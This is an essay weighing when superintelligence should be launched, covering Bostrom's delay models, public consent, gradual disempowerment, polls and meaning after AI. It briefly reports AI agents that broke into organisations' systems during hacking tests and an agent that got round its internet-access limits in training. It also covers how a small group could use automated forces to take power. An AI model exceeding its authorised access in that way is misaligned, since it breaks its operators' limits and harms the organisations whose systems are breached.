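At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay, or roughly 0.8% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If they would have had the same long lives as everyone else without the delay, it must lower the risk of everyone dying by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Waiting passes this test more easily when the risk is large. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 20% risk falls by two points in the first year. That saves about 164 million lives on average, while 62 million people die waiting. Once the risk is below about 8%, a year of research removes less than 0.8 points, and waiting loses more lives than it saves. The formula gives a slightly lower break-even point of 6%, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the launch, and the rest get a year of ordinary life.

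Bostrom's figure of 19% is about three times as high because his model has 2.5% of people dying each year, not 0.8%. He gets 2.5% by assuming that people have 40 years left and face the same risk of death at every age. Most people actually have a low risk now and a much higher one later, so 0.8% is the better figure for a delay of a few years. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, the best delay in the example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. But the rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best delay is probably somewhere between those two figures. Bostrom's model therefore overstates the harm of short delays, even for someone who cares only about existing people's lifespans.

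The formula also shows how differently people's interests are affected. With safety research still removing 10% of the risk a year, the break-even points are:

| Yearly chance of dying now | Launch once the risk falls below |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country) | 0%, so keep waiting |
| 0.8% (the world average) | 6% |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's model) | 19% |
| 10% (a very old or seriously ill person) | 48% |

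A 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, and so gains almost nothing if it arrives this year instead of next. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a surgeon can operate on one patient and leave the others alone, while superintelligence would affect everyone at once.

Bostrom acknowledges the conflict. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He answers the objection that people over 70 have already had a full life, and that the young should come first, by saying that old age seems less worth extending mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of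 life for excellent health.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of general intelligence. Until then, they can only study weaker systems and hope the lessons carry over. Afterwards, they can study the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at the old pace, and finally very slow progress as the remaining problems get harder.

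If this is right, a year of waiting just after the capability exists improves safety much more than a year of waiting beforehand. The best pause is then usually a few months or a few years long, and in several of his scenarios it is also better to speed up development before the pause. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should also let test results affect the timing, launching sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

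This plan needs someone who can stop at the right moment. The clearest candidate is a company with a lead over its competitors, which could use that lead to take extra precautions. But Bostrom says that any such lead is now only a few months, and a pause by one company lasts only until another catches up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare the advice to catching a falling knife. He adds that acting too early or too late could be very painful.

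Governments could enforce a longer pause, but Bostrom lists many ways that could go wrong. Development might move to secret projects, less cooperative countries or the military. Computing hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. A temporary ban could become permanent, or require a totalitarian system to enforce it. These are reasonable worries, and they are why he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. However, he doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and their likelihood may well matter more than whether the ideal delay is seven years or eleven.

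### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's best-known earlier argument supports the opposite conclusion. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he considered everyone who might live if humanity spread through space. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts his estimate at far more than 10^23 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would then save 10^11 lives on average, over ten times the number of people alive today. As Bostrom now summarises the paper, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

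The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different views about who counts. But the choice of view largely determines the answer before any modelling begins. The 2026 paper leaves the calculation under the other view for future work, which "might never get done", according to the paper's online introduction.

The forum post objects that the 2003 argument concerned events that would end all intelligent life, such as an asteroid strike. A superintelligence that killed us would still exist. This difference matters only if what it did afterwards had some value, and its having killed eight billion people is a reason to doubt that.

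A modest concern for future generations is reason enough to want a longer delay, even if a reader doesn't accept the enormous numbers. In Bostrom's simplest model, where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for existing people is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait about twice as long, nearly 20 years, and launch at a risk of about 6%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier attempt at the same problem, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would have reason to accept more risk.

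One reader objected online to Bostrom that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a strong objection to using the simple model to guide policy, because under that model any gamble with more than about a 3% chance of success is worth taking. Bostrom replied to similar complaints that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He considers it one part of a more plausible mixed view, and therefore worth examining by itself.

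### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of recommending speed in memorable phrases while leaving himself free to say, when challenged, that he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for which calculation he chose to publish first, and says the thought of policymakers using it gives him nightmares.

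He also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they wouldn't answer even 1%.

He cites no survey, but the guess is plausible. Someone who cared only about their own lifespan, believed the medical promises and still refused a 1% risk would have to value living 1,400 years no more than 1.01 times as much as living 40. Hardly anybody does, so people who refuse the risk much more likely doubt the promises or care about something the model leaves out.

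Bostrom's calculation leaves out the survival of humanity as a whole. He says in a footnote that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A certainty that half of all people die therefore counts the same as a 50% chance that everyone does. Many people would consider the second much worse, because it could leave nobody to continue their families, languages or anything else they care about.

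Bostrom expects people's concern for others to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents. This applies to affection between living people, but not to the wish that there should still be people in 200 years, which has no opposing wish to cancel it out. He accepts that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he postponed. When readers said that people also want to live in a world they understand, he replied that most of us already don't understand our devices, and that AI could explain things better.

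Häggström also objects that a few people would be gambling with everyone's lives, whereas in surgery the patient decides. He wants a solid majority of the world to consent first. Bostrom answers that it is useful to know how a choice would affect people, regardless of who makes it, and that the actual decision will probably not come from an ideal process.

### Whether the treatments would arrive

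Bostrom assumes the medical benefits in his models and offers little evidence for them, but his simple case holds up surprisingly well if they are doubtful. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful superintelligence gives people 1,400 years, and otherwise they get their usual 40. Their life expectancy after success is then 176 years, and the threshold is still 77%. If the chance is 1%, the threshold falls to about 25%.

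Doubt about whether the treatments will work has a larger effect on the number of lives lost by waiting. If there is only a 50% chance that they will work, a year's delay loses 31 million lives on average instead of 62 million, and it has to lower the risk by only 0.4 percentage points to make up for those deaths.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection to hurrying than it looks. If trials and manufacturing mean that treatments reach people ten years after the AI launches, postponing the launch by a year still postpones the treatments by a year. The exception is when something other than AI determines when people get treated. If countries needed ten years to build enough clinics and could start now, an AI that arrived in three years would not save many more people than one that arrived in five.

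The treatments might also come without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would change his answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to live to see it. But he treats such a breakthrough as a variation on his model and never estimates its likelihood. This is a serious omission, because much of what Amodei hopes for in medicine may need only specialised AI, or a general system that works in laboratories under close supervision. If so, a government could restrict the most dangerous systems and still get most of the cures.

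### Preserving brains while we wait

Another way to reduce the harm of waiting is to preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that later technology can revive them. In one method, technicians fix the brain with chemicals called aldehydes and then store it at a very low temperature. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, report that this method won prizes for preserving the wiring of a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. Nobody has shown that it works as well across an entire human brain.

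McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who work on brain preservation to answer a questionnaire in the spring of 2025, and 22 replied. On average, they gave a 38% chance that present methods would lose the information needed for revival even under ideal conditions. They also saw large risks outside the laboratory:

| What could prevent revival on its own | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Method inadequate even in ideal conditions | 38% |
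| Death too far from a provider | 36% |
| Procedure carried out badly | 35% |
| Death not noticed soon enough | 34% |
| Storage organisation fails | 33% |
| Humanity dies out first | 32% |

These risks overlap, so multiplying them would not give an overall chance of success. Respondents gave an average probability of 62% that whole brain emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. Like philosophers, they disagreed about whether an emulation would be the same person. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists. The implied 38% chance that such revival will never be possible is notable because it comes from people with reason to hope for a lower figure.

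McKenzie and colleagues suggest that wider use of preservation could relieve some of the pressure to develop advanced technology before people die of old age. In Bostrom's terms, people would lose less by dying before the launch. If every dying person were preserved and half of them were eventually revived, a year's delay would mean 31 million permanent deaths instead of 62 million. Preservation would also change what people want, because someone already in storage loses little by waiting another decade, provided the organisation survives, but would die with everyone else if a launch went wrong.

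Preservation could justify patience for an individual who has arranged it, but not yet for the world, because so few people choose it that it has almost no effect on the number of lives lost to delay. Even if one in a hundred dying people chose it and half of them were revived, the deaths from a year's delay would fall only from 62 million to 61.7 million.

### Pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

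AI companies did pause some of their work in 2026, though mostly because things had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

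On Bostrom's narrow count, even a small reduction in risk would justify these pauses. If a two-week pause delayed superintelligence by the full two weeks, about 2.4 million lives would be lost, so the pause would have to lower the risk of universal death by only 0.03 percentage points. The incidents also weaken the case for hurrying to build superintelligence before pausing, because the agents did their damage during testing, when Bostrom expects developers to study a finished system under controlled conditions.

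Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei to press ahead. In September, however, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

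Others rejected a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic had also weakened its policy in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, a condition that also limits Bostrom's voluntary pause.

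OpenAI went further in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round the limits on its internet access during training, and that OpenAI had paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is fairly close to being slow to berth, though it doesn't bind other companies.

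No general pause began in the first week of October. Gizmodo reported on 4 October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", a few days after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on 6 October, written by a model it has not released, and warned that some of the results could contain errors. If the results are correct, a company can share some of an advanced model's discoveries without releasing the model, and a late pause would then do less harm than Bostrom's models assume.

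## Consent and control in a world remade quickly

A fast transformation could cure diseases and still be illegitimate, because a few companies and governments would have chosen it for everyone else. Häggström raised this objection to Bostrom's comparison with surgery, and it applies to more than the risk of extinction. Even a perfectly safe AI that reorganised the economy within ten years would upend the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it.

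### Agreeing to a change nobody can refuse

A patient consents to an operation if she understands it, agrees to it and could have refused. Nobody can refuse a new economy in that way. If everyone had to agree first, a single objector could stop any large change. The same rule would also forbid a ban on AI, since people hoping AI will find a cure haven't agreed to wait.

Consent to such a change therefore has to be collective. On a reasonable definition, people consent collectively if they know roughly what is likely to happen, have a real say in the decision, and can stop or reverse the change if they dislike the results. A bare majority is probably not enough if the change would ruin the minority, so people who want to keep living as they do now also need some protection.

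Speed makes public consent and control harder. If AI fits a century of change into a decade, a government with a four-year term will oversee 40 years' worth before voters can replace it. By then the old firms may have closed, and workers may have lost the skills they would need to go back. The people who would die during a long debate also have a claim, which is a reason to decide promptly, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to whoever builds the technology first.

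### Whether people could stay as they are

Forced uploading fails any test of consent, and almost nobody defends it. People are more likely to be pressured into uploading. Suppose employers come to prefer uploads, and a person's friends move into virtual worlds that she can only visit. Nobody has threatened her, but staying biological becomes harder every year. People who only want to avoid AI could face similar pressure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that parts of culture could become impossible to take part in without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

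Enthusiasts often promise that people can stay as they are if they wish. The value of this promise depends on what those people would live on, where they would live, and whether anyone would have to listen to them.

Most people live on wages. Labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century, but if AI did nearly all work more cheaply, that share could fall towards zero. People would then need investments or payments from the state. Optimists picture a long early retirement on a universal basic income, with time for family and travel, and a much richer economy could probably afford it. However, Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. People might happily agree to the early stages without realising that their wages would later collapse.

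Land is a bigger problem, because AI can't make much more of it. As an invented example, suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of all income falls from 100% to 10%. Their income doubles. Suppose also that AI-run businesses want land as much as people do, for data centres, power stations and mines, so the same fraction of total income still goes on land. Its price then rises twentyfold, and people can afford only a tenth as much of it as before. They could have twice as much money and still struggle to pay for a home, or for food that takes a lot of land to grow.

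Homeowners would be safer than tenants, though a tax on the value of their land could still force them out. A government could solve the problem by reserving land for people, just as it could guarantee them an income. Either promise would depend on the government still having a reason to keep it.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without a coup, a rebellion by AI or even a sudden jump in its abilities. Their argument has six steps:

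1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
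5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its profits to shape the law, for example, and then use the law to make more profit.
6. If people lose enough influence everywhere, they can no longer command resources or change what happens, and may struggle even to stay alive.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. A café serves a worker because she has money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even dictators have some reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their rulers don't need to tax the public much, so they can ignore it.

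Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one no matter how much harm it did. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

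People might notice all this and still fail to stop it. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its economy or defence may fall behind its rivals. Rapid growth could also hide the problem, since most people would be getting richer.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state that can live on resource income can still answer to its citizens. Governments also support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, but they do so in societies where most other adults work. No society has ever existed that needs no human labour, so the argument is difficult to test.

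Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs. The step from the first to the second is the last in the argument and the least secure, because feeding everyone would take only a tiny part of a vastly larger economy. However, people without influence would depend on continued generosity, and could do little if it stopped.

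*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress doesn't have to be fast, though. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread, people will have longer to adapt their institutions, but firms and governments will still be under pressure to replace people with AI. The argument therefore applies to slow change as well as fast change.

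### Ownership, redistribution and AI delegates

One reply is that people could live on the profits of AI because they would own the companies. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, and AI-run firms accountable to nobody own the rest. Both earn 10% a year, but people spend three percentage points of that on living costs while the firms reinvest everything. People's share of capital falls to about 69% after 50 years and 36% after a century, though their wealth still grows about thirtyfold in the first 50 years.

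So ownership could protect people's living standards for a long time, and their influence for at least some decades, but it does not protect those who own no capital. Owners can also lose out when the most valuable kind of property changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

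The state could help people with no capital by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes. A ruler could threaten to stop payments to a troublesome city. Giving everyone shares in AI companies might be safer than a monthly payment, because confiscating property is more conspicuous than cutting a benefit, though a government that controlled the courts and police could do either.

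Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, which would argue for a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. A good delegate could read a 10,000-page law overnight and explain how it would affect its user. This would help with complexity, but it wouldn't give the user anything to bargain with, so the delegate's help would be limited if the other side didn't need the user. People would also have to trust the company that made the delegate.

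Governments could instead require human oversight of important decisions and limit what AI systems may own. The more these rules cost, the harder firms would try to get round them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see them mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment. They may be too pessimistic about costly rules, since rich countries did ban child labour even though it was cheap. But the workers who campaigned for those bans had the power to strike, which people would lose if nobody needed their work.

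### How a small group could seize power

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seize power, but the same changes would help someone who tried. Every dictator so far has needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to obey. Kulveit and colleagues note that these people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would refuse only if somebody had designed them to. AI surveillance might also detect a protest early enough for the police to stop it before it grew.

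Fast progress could make a small lead much more valuable. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, a company three months ahead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make its software eight times as efficient. Rivals and regulators would have little time to respond before the gap mattered.

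Even with efficient software, a company would still need weapons, factories or control of a government's computers to take power by force, and these take time to acquire. A head of government who already commands the armed forces and has automated them is probably more dangerous. If such a ruler also used AI to enforce the law and choose successors, the regime might last far longer than past dictatorships, which usually weakened when a leader died or lost the army's support.

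Keeping people in positions where they can refuse orders would reduce this risk, but it would also slow progress. Restricting the most powerful AI to one or two careful developers makes an accident less likely, but a would-be dictator then has fewer people to win over. Spreading the technology widely makes it harder to monopolize, but also helps criminals misuse it. Outside auditors who can inspect the few developers would help with both problems, as long as the government does not control the auditors too.

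### What the public wants

Opinion polls can't provide consent, because the respondents have no power to stop anything. They can show that it is missing.

The best-known survey on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results. Respondents first read a definition of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that, according to many researchers, expert-level AI could become superhuman within months or even weeks.

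Later polls asked about the pace of AI and about particular laws. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a Data for Progress poll on a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a poll by CBS News and YouGov. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) gives the dates of that poll.

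| Poll | Dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64% want superhuman AI developed only once it is shown to be safe and controllable, or never |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | over 1,300 likely US voters | 68% support and 25% oppose pausing advanced AI for a time and banning superintelligence permanently |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16 to 18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it |
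| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September 2026 | US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The wording of the question seems to matter a good deal. In the 2025 survey, 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and about 34% would allow it once it was safe. A year later, 68% in the Data for Progress poll supported a pause combined with a permanent ban. Opinion may have hardened after AI agents broke into other companies' systems during the summer of 2026. But the poll asked for a single answer to both proposals, so someone who wanted only the pause had to accept the ban or reject both. The CBS result suggests that many people would prefer something milder.

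People also tend to agree with whatever sounds sensible. In the 2025 survey, 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. Heavy regulation was the most popular option in the same group, so at least a few of them must have supported both.

The pollsters' sponsors also have interests. AI Impacts, a research group, warned in 2023 that Data for Progress might have an agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said of the survey that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the other 95% included everyone who was undecided and about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

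In the 2025 survey, 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Most still wanted proof of safety first. But the survey had separate questions about benefits and risks, and none about how many deaths from disease people would accept in return for more safety.

In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. This fits Bostrom's calculations, in which young people gain least from an early launch. But in the 2025 survey, opponents of superhuman AI were older than average, so age may not have a consistent effect.

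The institute published its survey just before its Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered on 22 October. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories in total.

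The second condition is close to a demand for collective consent, but the statement doesn't specify how much support would count as strong, or whose. The four polls are good evidence that Americans have not agreed to a race, but much weaker evidence that they want a permanent ban. All four covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, so they can't show what everyone else would accept.

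### Whether these visions serve the people who build AI

Some critics think the whole debate about superintelligence helps a small group keep control. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broad version of this case in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that hope for or worry about a radically different future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build AGI, and they trace some of the underlying ideas to twentieth-century eugenics.

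In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it. In his view, the warnings make them look indispensable, help justify enormous investments, and draw attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. Each AI company can also claim that it has to hurry because its competitors are less careful. He thinks executives mean "you can't stop us" when they say that nobody can stop progress.

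He adds that predictions of AGI in five to 20 years suit the companies, because the date is close enough to attract money and distant enough to postpone accountability. Past forecasts do fit this pattern, but the median Metaculus forecast has come much closer since 2020, so the predicted date is no longer just moving back as time passes.

The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't show that it is false. If Good's argument about machines that design better machines is mistaken, a premise or the reasoning must be wrong, whatever investors later did with the argument. O'Sullivan partly accepts this. He grants that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk, and objects mainly to what companies and politicians have done with that work.

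Commercial interest also explains only some of what people in these movements believe. Many people who worry about extinction support a prohibition on superintelligence, which would ruin the plans of several AI companies. The TESCREAL label covers people who want to accelerate AI, people who want to stop it, and some, like Bostrom, who have argued for long delays under some assumptions and short ones under others. Membership in one of these movements is therefore weak evidence of how fast someone wants AI to advance.

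Motives do matter when readers have to take somebody's word, as with Anthropic's rating of how much research its own models lead. Outsiders can't easily check that rating, though anyone can check the algebra behind an intelligence explosion. The reply about origins also doesn't refute O'Sullivan's political complaint. If superintelligence is possible and close, it matters even more that a few technologists are deciding whether to build it.

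## Meaning and human nature after a radical transformation

Even if superintelligence proved safe, nobody seized power and everyone agreed to the change, people might still lose something they value. They might have nothing worthwhile left to do, because machines would do everything better. Enhancement might alter their minds so much that they stopped caring about the people and projects they love now. Some philosophers and the Catholic Church also argue that human nature or dignity limits what we may do to ourselves, even if we would enjoy the result.

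### A world where nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if everything went well. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains its central distinction between "shallow redundancy", in which people have no jobs, and "deep redundancy", in which nothing needs their effort. A retired teacher is redundant only in the shallow sense. She doesn't have to work, but she still has to exercise to stay fit and study to learn Italian. In Bostrom's "post-instrumental" world, microscopic robots could condition her body while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she knew Italian.

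Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through hobbies, art, sport and conversation. This seems achievable, since many retired people already live well without jobs. Past economic growth is a poor guide to such a future, though. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now hardly need to work. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom guesses that we work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of our extra wealth on consumption, often to keep up with the neighbours. In a post-instrumental world, a billionaire might still want the longest yacht, but he couldn't get it by working harder, because AI would do any work better and more cheaply.

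The argument from deep redundancy is harder to answer:

1. A life has purpose partly because the person works towards something worthwhile that depends on their effort.
2. Mature AI could achieve almost any result better than a person could.
3. Very little that is worthwhile would then depend on anyone's effort.
4. People's lives would therefore lose an important source of purpose.

Bostrom takes this argument seriously but is still optimistic about such lives. They would be free of most of what makes life miserable now, which he thinks might be reason enough to want them. They could also contain far more pleasure than ours, and he suspects that people who sneer at this would change their minds if they tried it. The pleasure could come from contemplating something beautiful or understanding a difficult truth, so it need not be mindless.

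He also thinks that some purpose would remain. People could set themselves goals, as golfers do, and make doing it without a machine part of the goal. They could also give purpose to one another. The blog Astral Codex Ten's review of the book gives the example of one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference to somebody. Religious rituals and duties to the dead might survive too, because a robot can't fast for you on Yom Kippur, and if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

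The Everest pledge is a gimmick, as the same review complains, but ordinary life has similar cases. If a girl wants her father at her school play, his presence matters because she wants it, and nobody else can take his place, however capable. The second premise is therefore false whenever somebody wants a particular person to do something. How much purpose people kept would depend on how much they still cared about who did something, as well as how well it was done.

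Bostrom also questions whether a meaningful life has to achieve anything. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that it does, because meaning requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and people in a deep utopia would have better opportunities for that than we do. Hammerton objects that Bostrom shows that this view is plausible without defending it against its rivals, and never explains how to weigh lost meaning against extra pleasure. So Bostrom gives good reason for optimism to people who mainly want to enjoy and understand things, but much less to people who mainly want to be useful.

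### Raising a child and playing a game

Parenthood is a hard case for Bostrom. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* considers an AI nanny that would raise a child better than the parents could, because it would always be responsive and would even have the right flaws. Parents who insisted on doing everything themselves would be putting their own need for purpose ahead of the child's welfare.

This argument is convincing for some of what parents do. If the AI explains fractions better, a father who turns it down is not helping his daughter. The argument is less convincing when she has had a bad day and wants her father, because a more skilful comforter would still be somebody else. Similarly, many grandparents matter a great deal to a family even though they do little of the daily work of raising the child, who would be fed and educated without them.

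The comparison has limits, however. A father and daughter become close partly through years of meals, lifts to school and arguments about bedtime. If the nanny had handled all of that, the daughter might want the nanny when she had a bad day. Parents could keep some of these tasks even if this left the child slightly worse off, and most people would probably think that reasonable. So parenthood would survive deep redundancy, but parents would have to choose how much of the work to keep and could no longer tell themselves that the child needed them to do it.

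Games would lose much less of their meaning. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still play chess. Someone who lets a computer choose their moves isn't really playing, just as someone who takes a helicopter to the top of Everest hasn't climbed it.

Astral Codex Ten is less sure that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter could lift in two years, and there would be little point in holding the competition. If people could also redesign their bodies, the contest would mostly be about what the rules allowed. These problems matter more for sports that measure the body's limits than for chess or football, where each side has to respond to the other. Players could also agree not to look at the predictions.

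The main limit of games is that some people want the outcome to matter outside the game. A climber who knows that robots will rescue her if she falls is not taking the risk that earlier climbers took. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended and nobody would come to help. Such zones would restore the danger, but people would have to decide whether to ignore a dying climber who had changed her mind.

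### Losing touch with what you value now

Agar's wager about uploading depended partly on the fear that an enhanced mind would stop caring about what its owner cares about today. He develops this into a general argument in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Moderate enhancement improves an ability to a level within or close to what humans can now reach, such as giving an average person an excellent memory. Radical enhancement takes it far beyond anything humans can now do. Agar accepts the moderate kind and argues against the radical kind, roughly as follows:

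1. Much of what people value, including their friendships, careers and achievements, has its value for them because they experience it with human abilities.
2. Radical enhancement would replace those abilities with very different ones.
3. The enhanced person would therefore probably find many of these things trivial, and would have good reason to.
4. People have reason now to protect what they value now.
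5. They therefore have reason to refuse radical enhancement, even if they would be glad of it afterwards.

People often defend enhancement by predicting that nobody who had it would want to go back. Agar compares this to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with duplicates who are content with their new condition. Their contentment doesn't persuade anyone who is still human. This is a fair point, but it shows only that later approval isn't enough to justify a change. People can also come to approve of a change because it was an improvement, as they do after learning to read.

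Growing up is an obvious counterexample to Agar's argument. A six-year-old may love her toy xylophone and find adult conversation dull. By thirty she will have lost interest in the xylophone, but we don't think she should have refused to grow up. One reply is that she keeps loving some things, such as her parents and perhaps music, and lets go of the rest gradually. That suggests the danger lies mainly in sudden change. A person who became vastly cleverer overnight might have nothing to say to her husband, but a couple who changed together over a century might stay close.

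Gradual change makes it hard to say where moderate enhancement ends. If people improved some ability by 2% a year, nobody would notice much difference each year, but after a century the ability would be about seven times as great (1.02^100). Agar can fairly answer that a vague boundary is still a boundary, like the one between childhood and adulthood. But then his argument supports going slowly and checking what is being lost more than it supports stopping at any particular level.

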